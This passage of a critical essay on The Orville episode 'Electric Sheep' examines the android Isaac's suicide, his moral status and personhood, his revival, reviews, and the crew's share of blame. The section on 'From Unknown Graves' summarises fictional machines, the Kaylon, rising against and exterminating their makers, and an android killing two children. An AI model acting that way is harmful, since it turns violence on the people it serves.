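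The comparison doesn't fit Isaac because, unlike an omnipotent God, he can be destroyed and his work stopped, whether or not he minds. Chalmers therefore has the stronger case about a being like him. DeGrazia holds his view tentatively and offers doubters an amendment, under which a conscious being has moral status if it is sentient or has values. Isaac would qualify if he is conscious, since he values knowledge and, judging by what he did for Ty, at least one child's life.

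Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), arguing that a being's life can go well or badly for it even if it isn't conscious. According to one common theory, a life goes well when the being gets what it wants, and they think some artificial agents already have beliefs and desires. Isaac would easily count as having both. But the theory gives an odd result for his suicide, because at that moment he wanted to be gone. A defender could answer that his wish rested on a mistake about the future, and that his death was bad for him because what counts is what he would have wanted had he understood his situation.

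Schwitzgebel and Garza, by contrast, assume that human-like moral status requires consciousness or at least the potential for it, which seems the safer assumption. If Isaac has no conscious experience, it is hard to see who would lose anything by his death, even if he had goals. His status therefore depends on whether he is conscious, but nobody aboard asks.

More recent writing doesn't settle the question. Backman-Daniels, in *Science Fiction as a Guide for AI, Personhood, and Moral Consideration* (2025), uses stories by Isaac Asimov and episodes of *Black Mirror* to argue that if a machine shows sufficient signs of suffering, people should give its suffering the same weight as a human's, even when they can't be certain that it is conscious. This is a sensible precaution for machines that show distress, but it does little for Isaac, who tells everyone that he cannot be hurt. IFS's *Artificial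 Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), which is mainly about law, gives embodied human beings priority as holders of rights and duties, and uses legal cases about animals as a guide for the more autonomous systems. Under that approach, Isaac's intelligence wouldn't make him a legal person.

### What makes someone a person

A being can have moral status without being a person, as a cat does. DeGrazia favours the view that persons are sentient beings who understand their lives as a kind of story, which gives them long-term interests that rights protect. Isaac can recount his past and plan ahead, so if he is sentient, he is probably a person by this definition.

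Other definitions of a person don't mention feelings. Pruss, in *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, describes a person as a thinker and agent who is normally responsible for its thoughts and actions. By that definition, anyone who blames Isaac for the attack should also call him a person, and whoever wrote "MURDERER" on his wall was already treating him as one. Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, proposes that the law should recognize an artificial being as a person if it can think and communicate in complex ways, has a sense of self and a concern for its own plan of life, and can live in a community based at least on mutual self-interest. Isaac clearly meets the first condition, and his years of service suggest that he meets the third. The second is doubtful because he gave up his future without counting it as a loss.

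Varner extends his complaint about the series' arbitrary switches in his second article for Mind Matters, *When a Robot Commits Suicide*, where he calls Isaac's claim to personhood "not ambiguous so much as confused and contradictory". Part of the confusion is Varner's own, because his first article contrasts a robot with "a fully sentient being". A robot could be sentient, and on some accounts a being could be a person without being sentient. The characters disagree about Isaac, as the critics do, but that doesn't make the story contradictory.

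But Varner is right that something is missing, because Finn never says why Isaac is a person. When he dies, she points to his hidden feelings, but in sick bay she argues with him as if he had none. She could cite his ability to reason and choose, which would fit both scenes, but MacFarlane leaves viewers to work that out.

### Restored or copied

LaMarr's discovery raises the question of whether the Isaac who wakes is the one who died. Varner mocks what LaMarr found as "a backup, of a backup, of a backup file". If the backup held only information, Charly may have built a new being with Isaac's memories and left the original dead.

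The details mostly suggest that Isaac is restored rather than copied. Charly rebuilds the pathways in his own body, using a store of information that had always been inside his head. In MovieWeb's account, his first question is whether his attempt had failed, so he remembers making it and no stretch of his life seems to be missing. According to BreezeWiki, he had also transferred his consciousness to the ship's computer before an electrical burst "killed" him in 2419, and it later returned to his body. If moving the information always produces a copy, the original Isaac was gone long before the Kaylon attacked. Charly would then be hating a copy, and the revived Isaac would be a newer one who had taken no part in the attack, but nobody aboard thinks this excuses him.

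Backman-Daniels discusses the *Black Mirror* episode "Be Right Back", in which a bereaved woman buys an android replica of her partner and eventually tells it, "You aren't you". Ty's simulation of Isaac probably has the same defect, since it reproduces how Isaac looked and behaved to others, whereas the store preserved Isaac's own memories.

If LaMarr could have loaded the store into two Kaylon bodies, both would have woken up claiming to be Isaac, and they couldn't both be the same individual. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character rather than strict identity. On that view, the crew got back what they had reason to want. Isaac still isn't easily replaceable, because the store was failing and only one person aboard could use it.

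## Reviews, objections and the episodes that followed

Critics mostly admired "Electric Sheep". In May 2026 Rotten Tomatoes listed five reviews, all favourable, for a score of 100 per cent. That score is the share of favourable reviews, so individual grades are a better guide to how much critics liked the episode. Den of Geek gave it five out of five, Collider an A- and Geek Girl Authority a B+. Keng at TV Fanatic, Tell-Tale TV's *The Orville Review*, MovieWeb and TL;DR Movie Reviews all gave it four out of five. Jammer's Reviews gave it three stars, and only two of the season's other nine episodes got more. By June 2026, ten readers of Tell-Tale TV had given it an average of 3.7, which is too few votes to show what the audience thought.

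Critics who liked the episode mainly praised its seriousness. Den of Geek's reviewer found the script compassionate towards people who die by suicide and those they leave behind, and praised MacFarlane for leaving many of the saddest scenes without music, which makes Isaac's absence easier to feel. The reviewer also called Penny Johnson Jerald's performance as Finn "stellar". MacFarlane relies on her heavily, and told TVLine that he can write lines for her that would sound overblown from almost anyone else. He compared her to Charlton Heston and John Wayne.

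Reviewers were less sure about the lack of jokes. Melody McCune of Geek Girl Authority thought the subject called for less humour. Remus Noronha, reviewing for Collider, enjoyed the episode as "a rare treat" but hoped the rest of the season would be lighter, because he thought stories like this didn't fit well with the show's usual humour and wonder.

Reviewers disagreed most about Charly. Den of Geek compared her to Ensign Ro, the resentful officer who joined *The Next Generation* late and unsettled its cast to good effect. Noronha thought her anger was partly justified but still called her "easily the most unlikable character on the show" and considered her spiteful and a little racist towards the Kaylon. Keng found her two-dimensional until the scene where she sits down with Marcus.

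The most hostile review, EZ's *Stardate 06.15.2022.A* (2022) on SciFiHistory.net, calls Charly "Ensign Snotty". EZ found the episode clunky and uneven, with scenes about the refit that slow it down and a new fighter craft that has no real part in the main story. He also thought it formulaic that the person with the worst grudge against Isaac is the only one who can revive him. The complaint about padding is fair, since the episode lasts about 70 minutes and Isaac's story doesn't need the fighter. The coincidence is contrived too, but without it Charly would never have to choose between her hatred and his life.

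### Who is to blame for Isaac's death

A more serious objection appeared two days after the release, in Strange New Pod's *The Orville's Season Premiere Sends All the Wrong Messages Addressing Suicide* (2022). The reviewer, who had suicidal thoughts for much of adolescence, objects above all to what two characters tell Marcus. Finn says that Isaac made the wrong choice, "but it was his alone", and Charly says that when somebody takes their own life, "it's nobody's fault". The reviewer considers both lines irresponsible, because the crew bullied Isaac until he died and the officers let them. The reviewer argues that people who die after sustained bullying often believe they have no place in the world because somebody taught them to believe it.

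The evidence against the officers is strong. Keyali has watched the harassment, and Isaac confirms it to Mercer and Grayson while there is still time to act. Mercer speaks to Charly but tells her she might be right about Isaac. After Isaac's death, he says he "had no idea things were this bad", although he had seen the word on the wall. He relieves Charly of duty only when she refuses to help with the revival. Strange New Pod's reviewer thinks she should have faced a transfer or a court martial, and asks why nobody had arranged therapy for Finn's sons. Keng, who is much kinder to the episode, also thinks Mercer might have let crew members move to another ship if they couldn't serve with a Kaylon.

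Isaac's own explanation makes the crew's hostility the reason for his death. He concluded that they would work better without him because they had shown him, day after day, that they couldn't bear to be near him. If they had treated him decently, the same reasoning would have led him to stay. This answers the possible defence that harassment couldn't have driven him to suicide because he doesn't feel hurt, since it could have done so by giving him evidence that the crew would work better without him.

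"Nobody's fault" is false as a description of what happened on the ship, but it is easier to defend as something to say to Marcus, a boy with nightmares who told Isaac he wished him dead and now believes he killed him. Finn and Charly are trying to keep him from living with that guilt for the rest of his life. Marcus contributed to the death, but he didn't intend it and couldn't have foreseen it, and the adults around him had far more power to prevent it. Finn could have told him that without saying the choice was Isaac's alone.

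Charly's version, in which nobody is at fault, also conveniently clears her of blame for telling Isaac that he deserved all the pain in the universe. In the dialogue that Keng quotes, Charly says that people instinctively look for someone to blame after a suicide and "try to fill in the blanks", which is close to what she has done with Isaac since Amanda died. Keng wishes Charly had noticed that she also blames herself for Amanda's death.

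### Irillia's view

Strange New Pod's reviewer praised only one character on this subject, Irillia, who calls ending one's life "a personal decision". "Life isn't appealing to everyone," she tells LaMarr. "Tastes vary." The reviewer thought the episode badly needed another point of view and welcomed hers. Noronha also liked the attempt to imagine how other cultures might see suicide. Keng thought LaMarr's reply was too harsh and found the episode's message deliberately muddied.

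Irillia's view is odd support for the reviewer's argument, because she calls Isaac's suicide "a personal decision", which is very nearly what Finn tells Marcus. The two women disagree about whether Isaac's choice was wrong, but both treat it as his own. If the crew's cruelty pushed him into it, their descriptions are equally incomplete.

Her view also fits Isaac poorly. It makes most sense for someone who has thought about their life for a long time and doesn't want more of it. Isaac never says that he doesn't want to live, only that other people would be better off without him, and Finn later shows him a flaw in that reasoning. We can respect a person's considered wishes without deferring to a mistaken belief about what other people need.

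### Bringing him back

Strange New Pod's reviewer calls the revival a "cop-out". The reviewer acknowledges that real people survive suicide attempts and go on to get help, but objects that once Isaac is back, nobody on the ship is held accountable, and Finn then tells him that his decision was rash. The reviewer sees this as shaming the victim, because Isaac is corrected even though the crew's behaviour was the problem.

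Nick Hogan, writing for Tell-Tale TV, thinks the episode works because Isaac is revived. He suggests that the subject might have been too painful to take on with only human characters. Isaac is a machine his colleagues can restore, so the writers can show a funeral and a family in mourning, which they couldn't do in a story about a human who survived, and then have him explain himself and listen to an answer.

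That is a real advantage, but viewers who have lost somebody to suicide watch the Finns grieve as they did and then get Isaac back, which never happens outside fiction. Hogan's suggestion that human characters would have made the subject too difficult is also doubtful, because the series returned to it within a month with a biological character. In "A Tale of Two Topas", released on 30 June 2022, Topa is the child of a couple from the Moclan species, which considers female births shameful. Surgeons altered her sex to male when she was a baby. As Brett describes the episode, she becomes suicidally depressed, and one of her fathers, Bortus, goes against his culture so that she can live as a girl. Her other father, Klyden, walks out, saying he wishes she had never been born.

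Klyden's parting words are much like Marcus's to Isaac, but this time adults have already stepped in. Grayson encourages Bortus to act, the adults remove the cause of Topa's misery while she is alive, and Bortus tells her that he loves her. Strange New Pod's reviewer wanted somebody to do roughly the same for Isaac. This is the only episode of the season that Jammer's Reviews gave four stars.

### How the episode handles the subject

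The World Health Organization's *Preventing Suicide*, a 2019 guide for filmmakers, advises against showing the act or the method. It recommends showing that suicide has complex causes and that support from friends and family can help, and it suggests an advisory message at the start.

By those standards "Electric Sheep" does only moderately well. It shows Isaac's death on screen, though no viewer could copy the method. Strange New Pod's reviewer was baffled that the episode had no content warning. Tell-Tale TV and TL;DR Movie Reviews put warnings above their own reviews, and TVLine ended its article with a crisis line number.

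The episode does better on support. Finn asks Isaac directly about what he did and gets him to promise to seek her help. Jerald told TVLine that the scene taught her the value of having someone who will tell you "what you need to hear". She also thinks Finn needs such a person, and told Gizmodo that Finn is the ship's psychiatrist as well as its doctor, but "a doctor needs a doctor". That helps explain how Finn could misjudge the meeting in the boys' bedroom, where she was trying to be a therapist to both sides while also being Marcus's mother and Isaac's former partner.

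Some of Finn's advice is too sweeping. She tells Isaac that people who take their own lives can't distinguish the future from the present, and that no problem is so immense "that it can't be solved in time". The first remark describes Isaac's error well, but it isn't true of everyone. Some people foresee their future quite accurately, and someone with an incurable illness may know that time won't solve the problem. Isaac needed to hear that his own situation could change, which Finn had good reason to believe.

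Neither Jerald nor MacFarlane discussed blame in these interviews. Jerald came closest when she told Gizmodo that Finn has to teach her sons about "good people who make bad decisions". She was talking about Isaac's betrayal, but the description would also fit Marcus and Mercer.

### "From Unknown Graves"

Three later episodes take up the questions about Isaac's guilt and standing. "From Unknown Graves", released on 14 July 2022, uses flashbacks to show how the Builders treated the Kaylon. As Dan Persons describes in *The Orville's From Unknown Graves Asks Us to Consider the Flawed Logic*, the Builders refuse to admit that their servants are becoming sentient, and grow crueller as the servants assert themselves. Two children torture an android with a pain device, and it later murders them in their sleep. Persons writes that the torture "doesn't quite justify" the murders "but it gets close".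 That seems too generous to the android, because the children were doing what their parents had taught them, and the Kaylon went on to kill the rest of the species.

Persons is more persuasive about what followed. The Kaylon concluded from their owners' cruelty that all biological life was cruel and had to be exterminated. Charly generalizes in the same way when she blames Isaac for what the Kaylon did to Amanda. She begins to see this when she meets Timmis, a Kaylon soldier whom a scientist named Villka has reprogrammed to feel emotions. He tells her how the Builders made his people suffer, and says his new feelings have shown him that the war was a mistake. She makes peace with Isaac soon afterwards. Persons says she saved Isaac only because Mercer ordered it, but she had refused that order and changed her mind for Marcus's sake.

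The flashbacks help explain why the Kaylon feared biological life, but they don't excuse an attack on people who had never owned a Kaylon. They have little bearing on how to judge Isaac's own conduct on the voyage to Earth, though Timmis may be more relevant to that. If a Kaylon needs emotions to grasp that mass killing is wrong, Isaac was less guilty than a human would have been in his place. But he didn't need emotions to see that the Kaylon's case for war was badly reasoned, since he told their leader that the humans he knew didn't behave like slave owners.

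In the same episode, Finn persuades Isaac to try Villka's implant, which briefly gives him emotions. Making them permanent would erase his memory. Finn decides against it, choosing to keep the Isaac she knows even though he can't love her back in the way she had hoped.

Her choice is hard to reconcile with what she told Keyali after his death, that they were seeing how much he really felt. If Isaac needs an implant to have emotions, she was probably mistaken. But she now values him without those feelings, and treats his memories and character as what make him Isaac. These are a better basis for calling him a person than hidden emotions were, because everybody aboard can see them.

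### "Domino" and "Future Unknown"

In "Domino", released two weeks later, the Union acquires a weapon that could destroy the Kaylon civilization and has to decide whether using it would be justified. By then the Union has expelled the Moclans over their treatment of women, and the Moclans have joined forces with the Krill. When the Moclans and the Krill obtain the weapon, the Union and the Kaylon become allies to stop them, and Charly dies destroying it.

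Using the weapon would have punished every Kaylon for what their leaders ordered. In "Electric Sheep" Charly might have approved, since she blamed Isaac for the actions of his whole species, but she now gives her life to prevent it. Her death resembles that of Amanda, who also stayed behind to save someone else. Unlike Isaac, Charly could not have achieved her aim by asking for a transfer.

The ensign's death also affects the Kaylon. Astonished that a human would die to save them, they turn the wartime alliance into a lasting one. They had gone to war believing that all biological beings would enslave or destroy them if they could. A single clear exception is enough to refute that belief, even though one ensign's act is little evidence of how most humans will behave. Isaac had offered them the same kind of exception before the Battle of Earth, without sacrificing anything, and they ignored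 it.

The season ends on 4 August 2022 with "Future Unknown", in which Isaac surprises Finn with a proposal and marries her. Brett sees the wedding as the start of a momentous change for both humans and Kaylon. It also changes Isaac's position on the ship. A marriage rests on consent and promises, so the guests must accept that he can give his word and that Finn can hold him to it, but they don't have to believe that he feels anything.

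The wedding also suggests that Finn was right in sick bay when she told Isaac that the crew's attitudes would change. The people who once got up from his table now gossip about his engagement. But he never gets a hearing during the season, and nobody asks him to account for the ensign who died in the airlock, so the crew come to accept him without deciding how guilty he was.

### A fourth season

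Recent coverage of *The Orville* has mostly been about whether it will return. Hulu hadn't cancelled it, but several predicted dates have passed. In 2024 Scott Grimes, who plays Malloy, told a convention audience that he expected production to start in January or February 2025, according to TheWrap's *'The Orville' Season 4 Sets 2025 Production Start, Star Scott Grimes Says*, but it didn't start then. In March 2026 MacFarlane told The Hollywood Reporter that all ten scripts were finished. "I'm the problem," he said, because he hadn't found a year to make the episodes. TVLine's *Seth MacFarlane Offers A Hopeful Update On The Orville Season 4* reprinted his remarks. He added that Hulu was ready to go ahead, according to Bleeding Cool.

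That September, the owner of a small weapons-customization shop gave a stronger hint by posting on Reddit about an order from the series' props department. Walton (2026), in *New The Orville Rumor Has Sci-Fi Fans on High Alert*, reported that the label read "Orville S4", that the address was the production's old offices on the Fox lot, and that the prop was for an October shoot. The director Jon Cassar had already disputed reports of October filming in the United States and Prague. Begeek's *The Orville saison 4 refait parler d'elle, avec un indice troublant* (2026) took the order seriously but noted that nobody had officially announced a new season.

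It is unclear whether filming began in October. On 6 December, *Before The Orville, Seth MacFarlane Appeared In Two Star Trek Episodes* (Ali, 2026) described a fourth season as "on the way", but its only support was MacFarlane's interview from March.
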